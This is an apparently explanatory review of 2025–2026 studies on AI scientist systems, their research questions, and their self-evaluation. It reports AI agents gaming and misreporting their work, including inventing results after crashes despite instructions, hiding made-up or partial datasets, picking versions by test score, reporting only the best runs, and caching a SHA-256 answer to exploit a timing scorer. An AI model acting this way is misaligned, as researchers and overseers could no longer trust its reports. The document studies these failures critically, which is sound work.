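Some gains during development came from errors. In the image task, the test program processes familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent repeatedly wrote code that adjusted each image's score using its batch's average, which leaked information about the image's group. An expert would see at once that this is invalid, but the test score improved, and the system had no other way to judge its progress.

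Agents4Science rejected papers from an earlier version of the system. The conference's AI reviewers found the work technically sound but criticised the small improvements, the modest novelty and the weak explanation of why the methods worked. Miyai and colleagues agreed, and thought that people would probably need to intervene in the choice of ideas to get more innovative ones. Giving the system a problem may therefore produce a more competent paper but leave it less opportunity to frame an interesting question.

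### What acceptance leaves out

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and of some interest to the venue's audience, but they do not see the questions the author could have asked instead. The workshop's reviewers could tell that compositional generalisation was an important topic, but not whether the proposal about it was the best of the forty or just the one people had liked. An acceptance shows that a system, usually with help in choosing, can arrive at a question experts will tolerate, but not that it chose well among the alternatives.

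It is also hard to know how many failures lie behind each success. Yamada and colleagues said they were testing whether the system could get one paper through review, not how often it would. Intology submitted a single paper to ACL because it considered that one valuable enough. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read, so Carl's four submissions may have come from a much larger pool. Companies also have little reason to announce rejections. If twenty groups each submitted one paper with a 10% chance of acceptance, there would be an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

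Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) examined a less selective sample in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*. They ran all 801 submissions to their workshop through a program that detects machine-written text. Heavily machine-written papers were accepted much less often than the others, and over 90% of the papers the workshop chose as its best contained little or no flagged text. For 24 heavily machine-written submissions that had both human and machine-written reviews, the machine-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average.

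The detector measures only prose style, so it cannot distinguish an excellent study whose English a careful researcher polished with a language model from unchecked agent output. An accepted paper can also combine human and machine work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that helped researchers extend an unusual method of training neural networks. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the resulting paper for a main conference talk. The researchers had checked the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript, and they said explicitly that people had produced the paper with the system as a tool.

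## Autumn 2025: how well the systems judged their own work

Conference reviewers see a paper only after the work is over, but an AI scientist system has to judge what its experiments have shown during the run. That judgment affects its questions as much as its answers. Suppose a system ran the wrong-labels experiment from the opening example and found that human mistakes did no more harm than random ones. The hypothesis might be false, in which case the system should move on to a new question. But the program might also have loaded the random labels twice, or too few pictures might be mislabeled to make a difference. A system that cannot tell these cases apart has no basis for deciding whether to keep the question, change it or repair the test.

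Most systems of 2025 used a language model to judge their work, either by grading the finished paper or by picking the best experiment along the way. This judgement matters more as the systems produce more proposals.

### The Automated Reviewer

Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer has a language model review the manuscript five times, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The output includes strengths, weaknesses and scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality. The model then acts as the area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the others' opinions, and decides whether to accept the paper.

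Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions. ICLR's decisions on older papers may have been in the model's training data, so its results on papers from 2025 are the better test. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment on different papers, in which two groups of reviewers independently judged the same submissions.

| | Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
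|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that they would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that they would reject | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers a reviewer rejects. The Automated Reviewer matches people on this measure but makes the opposite errors. People reject half of the good papers and accept few bad ones, while the Automated Reviewer accepts half of the bad papers and rejects few good ones.

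The Automated Reviewer errs mostly by accepting bad papers, which matters more when good papers are rare. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and ten deserve acceptance. On average, the Automated Reviewer would accept 8.3 of the ten and 46.8 of the other 90, so only 15% of its roughly 55 acceptances would be deserved. Human reviewers would accept 4.8 of the ten and 15.3 of the others, so about 24% of their 20 acceptances would be deserved. Picking papers at random would give 10%, so the Automated Reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a paper is good.

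The system's rejections are more informative, since only about 4% of the papers it turned down deserved acceptance. It could therefore serve as a cheap first filter, but it shouldn't make final decisions.

The 52% figure has a margin of error of ten points either way, so the share of deserved acceptances could be anywhere from 13% to 18%. "Deserved" means only that a conference would have accepted the paper, and the human column shows how often two groups of reviewers disagree about that.

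Sakana AI nevertheless announced that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". It cited a balanced accuracy of 69%, which is the figure for the older papers, and an F1 score better than the agreement between human reviewers. F1 combines the share of good papers that a reviewer finds with the share of acceptances that are right, and it tends to rise when a sample contains more good papers. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 papers in the test. On such a sample, human reviewers with unchanged error rates would score about 0.57 instead of the reported 0.49, nearly halving the gap to the Automated Reviewer's 0.67.

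The larger problem is that people wrote the papers in this test, and reviewers can usually assume that people ran the experiments they describe.

### Results that nobody obtained

In May 2025, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on research tasks drawn from the announcements of 201 machine-learning workshops. Each task gave a theme and left the choice of idea to the system. For ten of the tasks, the coding agent Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment.

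Chen and colleagues went through the execution records to find out why. Often the code had crashed or software it needed was missing. The agent then wrote a program to generate plausible numbers and reported those. It still did this when its instructions explicitly forbade inventing results.

A crash may mean that the idea needs more computing power than the system has, or a data set that does not exist. A researcher would respond by changing the plan. An agent that covers up the crash with a simulated success deprives the later stages of this information.

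Human experts caught some of the invented results because the numbers made no sense. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. The LLM judge caught more of them because it could read the code as well as the paper. On average it gave the papers 3.73 out of 10 for soundness, compared with 4.42 from the experts.

Chen and colleagues also compared their own agent with AI Scientist-v2, using OpenAI's o4-mini for most of the work. Human annotators confirmed invented results in more than half of the tasks for both systems, and equally often found descriptions of methods the system had never implemented. Nearly all of AI Scientist-v2's papers had both faults. Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the ideas were not feasible with the resources available. They thought the core limitation was that the agents could not check beforehand whether an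 idea was practical and flag it if it was not.

The proposals' scores did not indicate that the finished papers would be weak either. The LLM judges rated the significance of the ideas between 8.4 and 8.7 out of 10 on average, depending on the model that had written them, while the finished papers on the ten tasks averaged about 5. The significance scores also varied so little from one idea to the next that they were little help in choosing between them.

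The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed on which system was better. Gemini gave AI Scientist-v2's papers an average overall score of 5.0 and the other agent's papers 2.2, while Claude gave them 3.5 and 5.7. Chen and colleagues argue that their judges are reliable because the judges' scores differed from the experts' by about as much as two experts' scores differed from each other. But they averaged the two judges' scores first, which gave AI Scientist-v2 4.25 and the other agent 3.95 and hid the fact that the judges ranked the systems in opposite order. A system that used Gemini to choose between two projects could easily make the opposite choice if it used Claude instead.

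### Four controlled tests

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (September 2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for faults subtler than invented results. They tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, a system designed to carry out a researcher's own idea with as much human help as the researcher wants. They made up a problem so that it would be new to every model. The systems had to develop a classifier to tell whether a string of coloured shapes follows a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

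In one test, Luo and colleagues examined how the systems chose benchmarks, the data sets on which researchers compare methods. They made twenty, from very easy to very hard, gave them meaningless names, shuffled the list and told the systems to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was the best score supposedly reached on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. When AI Scientist-v2 saw these scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% without the scores, about what chance would produce. The model may have treated a high score as a sign of a well-established benchmark, but it still disproportionately chose the data sets that left the least room for improvement.

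Agent Laboratory had no preference for easy data sets, but in 82% of the runs in which it chose any data sets, it took the first four on the list. Random selection would produce that result about once in 4,845 runs. Choosing data sets is a small instance of problem choice, and both systems did it badly. Agent Laboratory relied on the order of the list and the other system on a misleading cue, instead of considering what an experiment with those data could reveal.

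To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that has not seen those labels can then get only about 80% or 70% right, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at them. Neither system did so in any of its 20 runs. But AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four runs because it had used a small part of the data or made up a data set. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and made up a data set in another, explaining in its logs that the made-up data would speed up training or prototyping. It did not disclose the change in either paper, and AI Scientist-v2 sometimes left such changes out of its papers too.

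The prompt had given the systems the best known score, 80% or 70%. A jump from 80% to 100% on a problem with no known solution should make any researcher suspicious, and checking which data the program had loaded would have shown whether the result was valid. The first AI Scientist had made the same mistake when it wrote up an energy-saving method that supposedly outperformed the one it was meant to approximate.

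The systems chose metrics carelessly, but Luo and colleagues found no sign that they did so to flatter their results. The researchers provided two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours, and arranged the errors in the test data so that one measure always gave a worse score. When the shape measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better score. AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and substituted others, such as its training loss.

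### Picking the winner by its test score

The most serious result concerns how the systems choose which experiment to develop or report. Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose between versions of a method, and measure the final version once on the third (the test data). If they choose the version with the best test score, that score no longer shows how well the method will do on new examples, because some versions score well by luck.

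Luo and colleagues picked five versions of each of 20 projects, such that the best version in training was also the best in validation and on the test data. They recorded which version each system's own scoring step selected. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the worst version in training and validation had the best test score, and repeated the selection.

| Version selected | Agent Laboratory: original → reversed | AI Scientist-v2: original → reversed |
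|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 49.0% |

After the reversal, AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst version about half the time. A version that does badly in training and validation but very well on the test data most likely has a bug, so the system also had a chance to notice that something had gone wrong.

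The bias came from both the language model and the builders' scaffold, which passed the test scores to the scoring step. Withholding the scores until the end would remove this bias but would not improve the model's judgement about which version was worth pursuing.

### What a reader of the paper can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outside reader could find such faults. For each of the four faults, they collected 200 examples from the two systems' projects, half with the fault and half without, and had a Gemini model classify them. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 46% to 80%.

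The figures for leakage and misuse of metrics may be too optimistic, because those faults were rare or absent, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and changed the logs to match. Even with access to all the material, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Still, the comparison points to a basic weakness of the Automated Reviewer. Because it never sees the code, it cannot detect when a system tried ten versions and reported one. Luo and colleagues recommended that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of any machine-run study.

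In May 2026 Shah presented the findings at a research integrity conference in Vancouver. A *Science* news story, excerpted by Library Learning Space (2026), listed "making up data" among the systems' faults, along with p-hacking, which means running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. Luo and colleagues found that the systems sometimes generated a practice data set without mentioning it. "Making up data" is a harsh description of that behavior and better fits the agents in MLR-Bench.

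The developers did not dispute the results. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped build Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and added that such systems already carry plenty of disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. Jeff Clune of the AI Scientist team said that they were not advocating publishing the outputs "as is". That is a fair reply to the worry about unsound publications, but a supervisor who reads only the finished paper will miss most of these faults, and by then the system will have been building on them for the whole run.

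### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on the models of 2026. The nearest equivalent is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Scientists, most of whom had written the original papers, chose the direction of each follow-up and set its conditions, so the study tested how well the agents carried out and checked research when the question was largely given.

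Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, in which breaking any one condition meant failure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, was therefore much more reliable than the rest, but it was also the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, but it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. A system that used such a verdict to decide when to stop would stop at different points depending on the judge.

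Outright invention of results had become uncommon. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were real values from the agent's files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, such as one run's score presented as the average of three. This looks like progress since MLR-Bench, where the numbers often came from no experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

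Misplaced numbers are also harder to catch. A program that only checks whether the reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results. Claude Opus 5.5, given the surrounding text and the closest matches from the files, still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see how the agents had checked their own work. In 58, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model under two settings but scheduled them under only one. It then built its completeness check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported that all 41 runs were done when four were missing. Later reviews relied on the same check.

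In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall, or went on with a weaker solution, instead of trying again. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full data set and on all three materials it tried to transfer the method to. After many attempts to improve the method, it acknowledged the failure and wrote the paper around it. Self-criticism includes changing course, so an agent that only lists its problems as limitations has not fully done it. Still, reporting a failure honestly is much better than hiding it, and a person would also have stopped at some point.

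Selective reporting has also persisted. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. They mentioned this in passing or not at all, though their transcripts showed that they knew about the practice. Without the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Agents in another field had similar trouble with unwelcome results. In a 2026 study of chemistry tasks, agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the cases, and changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

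The most encouraging evidence comes from an experiment that Schmidgall helped to lead, whose results appeared in November 2026. For twelve weeks, 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, published studies and commented on one another's work. They also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from, which directly addresses the problem of misplaced values. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that in the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. Nobody had required this, but unlike a system working alone, they had an audience of other agents.

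The same agents overstated null findings and overlooked errors in their code when evaluation relied only on a paper's text, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal whose reviews involved running the code and so caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

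## 2026: machine-made questions and hypotheses compared with scientists' own

In 2024, Si and colleagues had people rate ideas on topics the researchers had chosen in advance. Two studies from 2026 looked at earlier steps of research. One tested whether models can find a good question in the literature, and the other compared the hypotheses that models and working scientists propose for the same puzzle. Both also used language models as judges and found that they predicted experts' opinions poorly.

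### Reconstructing the question behind a paper

Papers often do not state their research question, so Sinhahajari and colleagues had to reconstruct it for RQ-Bench. They started with about 200,000 computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026 and kept only highly cited ones published at a conference or in a journal. For each paper, language models identified the earlier works that had influenced it most, the gaps its authors saw in those works, and its own contributions. A model then wrote questions linking the gaps to the contributions, which gave 1,434 questions from 746 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each question with the full paper and judged that the paper addressed it 98% of the time. People checked 50 questions and approved them all.

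These checks confirm that the paper answers the question, but not that the authors began with it. Researchers often settle on a question after they know what they have found, and a question reconstructed from a successful paper is likely to look well chosen. The citation filter also means that most of the human questions are ones that turned out well.

Six models received the influential earlier papers, listed the gaps they found and wrote five questions each. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also judged every question, scoring it from 0 to 3 on three measures. Originality is how far the framing goes beyond the background papers, and gap addressing is how clear and central the targeted gap is. Non-obviousness is whether the question is more than the next experiment any reader would propose. The table shows the judges' average scores for the human questions and for the highest-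 and lowest-scoring models.

| | Originality | Gap addressing | Non-obviousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human question | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.5, best of five | 2.79 | 2.98 | 2.08 |
| Qwen3-30B, best of five | 2.18 | 2.77 | 1.64 |

Even the weakest model outscored the human authors. Both judges scored GPT-5.5 highest, so they were not simply favouring their own questions. But for each measure, the comparison sets the best of five machine scores against a single human score. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, one of the five machine questions would come first 83% of the time. The real scale has only four points, so ties reduce this advantage. The gap-addressing scores mean especially little, because the models were prompted to base every question on a gap they had just listed.

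### Two experts against two judges

Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked two experts to compare each of 50 human questions with GPT-5.5's best question from the same background papers. The experts did not know which questions were human and judged only non-obviousness.

| Evaluator | Human question less obvious | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
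| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts and the LLM judges tended to have opposite preferences, and an expert agreed with a judge on only 22% to 40% of the pairs. Sinhahajari and colleagues call the judges' high scores a "novelty mirage".

The experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, and they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, since both usually chose the human question. The first expert's preference for the human questions, 39 pairs to 7, is unlikely to be luck, but the second's, 28 to 19, could easily be. The results are therefore good evidence that the LLM judges do not share the experts' preferences, but weaker evidence that the human questions were much better. They also give little help in deciding which of two particular questions is less obvious.

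The best-of-five rule affects this comparison too. Gemini's 82% is almost exactly what random ranking without ties would produce. The experts saw only the best-scoring of GPT-5.5's five questions and still mostly preferred the human one. If the scores were reliable, that was the model's best question, but if they weren't, one of the other four may have been better.

### Source-bound questions

GPT-5.5's question based on the AlphaZero paper is one example of the narrowness that the experts complained about. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. GPT-5.5 asked how AlphaZero's inputs and scoring would have to change for it to play well under shogi's entering-king rule, which settles some games in which the kings have crossed the board. The human question was how to build tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, into the training of language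 models so that they get feedback on each step of their reasoning. Both experts found the human question less obvious, but both LLM judges chose GPT-5.5's.

GPT-5.5's question is specific, answerable and perhaps new. But it is source-bound, because it makes sense only as a question about AlphaZero, and few people outside computer shogi would care about the answer.

The narrowness was partly due to the prompt, which barred the models from introducing themes from outside the supplied papers. This rules out bringing language models into a question about board games. The human authors did not have this restriction and were writing years after AlphaZero. Sinhahajari and colleagues removed this instruction, along with the demand for specific and answerable questions, and tried again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 3, the source-boundedness of its broadest question fell from 1.00 to 0.47,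 the same as the human average. But in 50 new comparisons, the experts still found the human question less obvious in 62% and 56% of cases. The instructions explain much of the narrowness, but probably not all of the experts' preference.

When Gemini's questions became broader, the novelty scores it gave them fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. Very specific questions contain details that no background paper mentions, which may be why Gemini rated them as more original.

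LLM judges did recognise narrowness when asked about it directly. In the first set of 50 pairs, they rated the human question as less source-bound 82% and 90% of the time. Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that these verdicts agree with the experts' sense of what is obvious, because the verdicts matched the first expert's choices in 72% to 76% of cases and the second's in 46% to 50%. However, always picking the human question would have matched 78% of the first expert's choices and 56% of the second's. The judges could tell that machine questions were generally narrower, but this did not help predict which ones an expert would like.

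Some of the machine questions were good. In one comparison, both experts and both judges preferred GPT-5.5's question of whether supervising a model's written reasoning for safety could remove harmful content without making its answers less useful. In another, GPT-5.5 proposed editing an agent's written reasoning to test whether it causes the agent's next action. The human question was how an agent can manage a long series of tool calls without losing its train of thought, and both experts found it less obvious. But GPT-5.5's question seems at least as important, because people who monitor agents by reading their reasoning need to know the answer. The experts did not rate significance, so RQ-Bench can't show which question was more worth asking.

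### Hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles

The second study started with the question already given. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, some factual background and the authors' own hypotheses. A filter discarded cases where the puzzle or background gave the hypothesis away. One puzzle was why borrowers who are jointly responsible for a loan repay more reliably than similar people who borrow alone. The human hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure one another.

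Twenty-six models proposed hypotheses when given only the puzzle and background. The papers' authors each received five hypotheses to rate from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 took part and provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The study can compare the kinds of hypothesis that models and people write. It does not test whether models can find a puzzle, because people had framed every one. Its ratings also cannot show whose hypotheses were better, because the authors did not rate their own alongside the machine-made ones.

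The clearest difference was in how often scientists and models proposed null hypotheses, which state that an effect or difference does not exist. In the wrong-labels example, the null hypothesis is that people's mistakes harm a classifier no more than random ones. Scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses, but every model did so even less often, including agents that could search the web. The program that counted them searched for explicit wording such as "no effect", so it may have missed some that were phrased less directly.

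A null hypothesis can challenge the question itself. Someone who suggests that joint responsibility has no effect on repayment, and that lenders choose safer people for group loans, is questioning whether the puzzle exists as stated. A system that almost never proposes null hypotheses will tend to accept whatever premise it is given.

The results on diversity were more mixed. Bao and colleagues measured how much the hypotheses differed in meaning. Ordinary chat models produced similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, covered a wider range. The comparison of their range with the human authors' was inconclusive, so the study does not establish whether one was wider or the two were equal. The repetitive lists from 2024 came from older models that were not trained to reason this way.

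### The scientists preferred familiar hypotheses

The scientists were biased too. The closer a machine hypothesis was to what they had proposed themselves, the more feasible and probable they found it, and the less novel. They were also more willing to adopt closer hypotheses, even when Bao and colleagues held those three ratings fixed. An increase of 0.2 in similarity, on a scale where identical texts score 1, went with about a quarter of a point more willingness. The scientists also gave a hypothesis's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty when deciding whether to adopt it.

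Some of this is sensible, because authors have usually thought hard about their puzzle and a hypothesis close to theirs may be more likely to be true. But scientists may be wrong to reject an unfamiliar hypothesis, so expert ratings are an imperfect standard for judging machines.

LLM judges did not reproduce the scientists' ratings well. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions and rating scale, and no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models gave most hypotheses similar scores, somewhat above the middle of the scale.

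The group then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on the scientists' ratings to produce a reward model, which scores outputs and can be used to train other models. They tested it by having it predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The biology version was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability, while the leading general-purpose reward models stayed close to 50%. Bao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27% over the strongest alternatives.

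That figure depends on how the alternatives judged the hypotheses. When OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored the two hypotheses separately, it picked the right one on novelty only 43% of the time, because it often gave both nearly the same score. When it compared them directly, it was right 61% of the time on novelty, 59% on feasibility and 61% on probability. Direct comparison reduces the reward model's lead to roughly three to eight points. Bao and colleagues object that answers in direct comparisons could change when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

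The reward model shows that a program can learn part of scientists' taste from examples. It will probably also learn their preference for the familiar, because the feasibility and probability ratings it was trained on reflect that preference.

### Similar ideas across many papers

Two larger comparisons looked at whole collections of ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers, identified four to eight earlier works behind each one, and had nine models each propose an idea from the same works. A need to connect separate lines of research motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of machine ideas.

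The prompt partly encouraged this pattern by giving the models several papers and telling them to look for gaps across them. But the human authors had built on the same works and usually did something else with them, such as explaining a failure or measuring something nobody had measured. The individual machine ideas often looked fine. Claude Sonnet 4.6's, for example, scored slightly higher than the human ideas for identifying a precise obstacle. Bao and colleagues' diversity measure could miss this repetition, because ideas can be far apart in meaning even if most of them follow the same template.

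*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in those fields from January to August 2026. On average, the proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as the new papers matched one another. A poor match is not necessarily a fault, since an original proposal would match nothing, but experts who reviewed a sample without knowing the source gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper.

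The proposals matched human papers on problems and motivations much more often than on concrete approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a direction into a specific plan, which suggests that choosing a problem is not always the weaker step. Their test included several small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the best models might do better. The test also counted a match if the broad problem was the same, and picking a popular problem in a busy field is easier than finding a good question within it.

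### One sentence in the prompt

Developers often use an LLM judge's novelty scores to show that their system has better ideas than its rivals. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how much these judgements depend on the set-up. They collected ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers had clearly praised or disputed their originality, and kept only those near the top or bottom of their research area. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas from only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the praised papers. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and AI ideas, most of them pairs that a strong LLM judge had got wrong. The professor didn't know which ideas were human, and chose the human one every time.

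Six models then judged which idea in each pair was more novel. In one version of the prompt, Sternlicht and colleagues told the models that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not. When they left this out and simply asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with a generated idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%. Its answer changed on 55.8% of the pairs, although both prompts presented the same ideas.

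The missing sentence did give the judges some information, that exactly one idea was novel. Verdicts could also be ties, so not every changed verdict was a full reversal. But a developer could reasonably choose either prompt, and when the two prompts lead to different verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict must be wrong. The effect also varied between judges. A change that helped one could harm another, and the judge that looked steadier on human ideas could be less steady on machine ideas.

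More computing did not reliably help. Giving the judges related papers improved some judges' results and made little difference to others'. One judge first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the human reviewers had, but after receiving separate papers on each concept, it classified the idea as merely a direct combination of existing parts. The novelty checker from AI Scientist-v2, which searches the literature repeatedly, did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt with the same underlying model.

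Claude Opus 4.6 judged fairly well whether a single idea was novel, with an average F1 of 0.89 when the less novel ideas were machine-made. But these ideas came from opposite extremes, and a system choosing among its own proposals usually has to distinguish between much closer ones. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of two models from the same family, changing the prompt altered between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points. A team that tried several prompts could easily find one that made its system look better.

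### Reading the judgement from inside the model

In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) suspected that models recognise novelty better than their scores suggest. They used 1,381 machine-learning ideas with novelty scores from 1 to 5 based on human judgements. Six leading models gave nearly all the ideas a middling score, and five of the six never correctly identified a 1 or a 5. Yet the models' written explanations covered most of the points the experts had made.

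The proposed remedy has three steps. First, a model reasons in words about an idea's novelty, without giving a number. Next, a simple statistical classifier trained on the experts' scores predicts the score from the model's internal activity at the end of that reasoning. The program then inserts a description of the predicted score into the model's text, and the model writes an explanation to match.

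This method improved on the best competing method by 22.3% on average, and the models gave very high and very low scores more often. The results were still poor in absolute terms. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each of the five scores, rose to between 20 and 25 out of 100, while picking a score at random would give up to about 20. The method may recover some information that the stated scores leave out, but this is weak evidence that the models internally represent which ideas are novel. It also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the companies behind most leading models do not provide.

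LLM judges look better when they rate whole proposals. *EvoScientist* (2026), a paper on a system that generates ideas, reports that its LLM judge agreed strongly with three PhD-level annotators on 120 pairs of ideas. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared LLM judges with two experts on 50 proposals. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the three best judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. A third expert would probably have correlated with that average at about 0.63, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so these judges were only a little worse than another expert. But a judge can check a proposal's method and plan for clarity and completeness, and a bare question offers much less to check.

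### When models both propose and judge

A weak judge can still be useful if its errors are random. Suppose a system writes 100 questions and keeps the one its judge scores highest. If the scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the questions' real quality, the chosen question will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with about 2.5 for a perfect judge.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a system that revises its work to raise its score will learn to exploit them. In RQ-Bench, Gemini gave higher novelty scores to the narrower set of questions. A system that kept rewriting its questions to raise Gemini's score could make them more and more source-bound while its recorded scores kept improving. A different judge model might not help, since DeepSeek V4 Pro also preferred GPT-5.5's questions to the ones the experts favoured.

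If the AI co-scientist's tournament ranks a wrong hypothesis first, a laboratory experiment can later show that it is wrong. Experiments don't expose a bad research question in this way. An agent could modify AlphaZero for the entering-king rule, run the experiment properly and report a true result, and nothing in the data would show that the question was not worth studying.

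## 2026: stronger models run whole projects

By the summer of 2026, an agent could spend days on one research project and run hundreds of experiments without help. Broken code was no longer the main obstacle, so researchers could look for other weaknesses. Their tests gave agents different amounts of freedom. Some gave the agent a score to improve, some gave it a question to answer, and some gave it only a theme.

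### A score to raise

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as making a program run faster or predicting the next image in a sequence. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor solution, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and a program that scored attempts from 0 to 1. Each model tried each task three times.

The agents usually produced working solutions. To see how original these were, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 sort each model's best attempt at each task, 252 solutions in all, into eight categories. In 111 of the solutions, the agent had added several established techniques to a standard approach. People then reviewed every solution that Opus 4.8 had labelled a novel approach and kept the label for only three.

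Another 16 solutions exploited the scoring. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up the calculation of SHA-256, a kind of digital fingerprint. Its program calculated the fingerprint during a warm-up and returned the stored answer during the timed test. This raised the score by 0.62 without making the calculation any faster.

The count of 16 exploits to three novel approaches probably makes the agents look worse than they are. Picking the highest score out of three attempts favours those that cheated. People also checked only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had called novel, so they could reject false discoveries but not find missed ones. There is also no human figure for comparison, and an engineer with eight hours to make a program faster will usually combine known techniques too.

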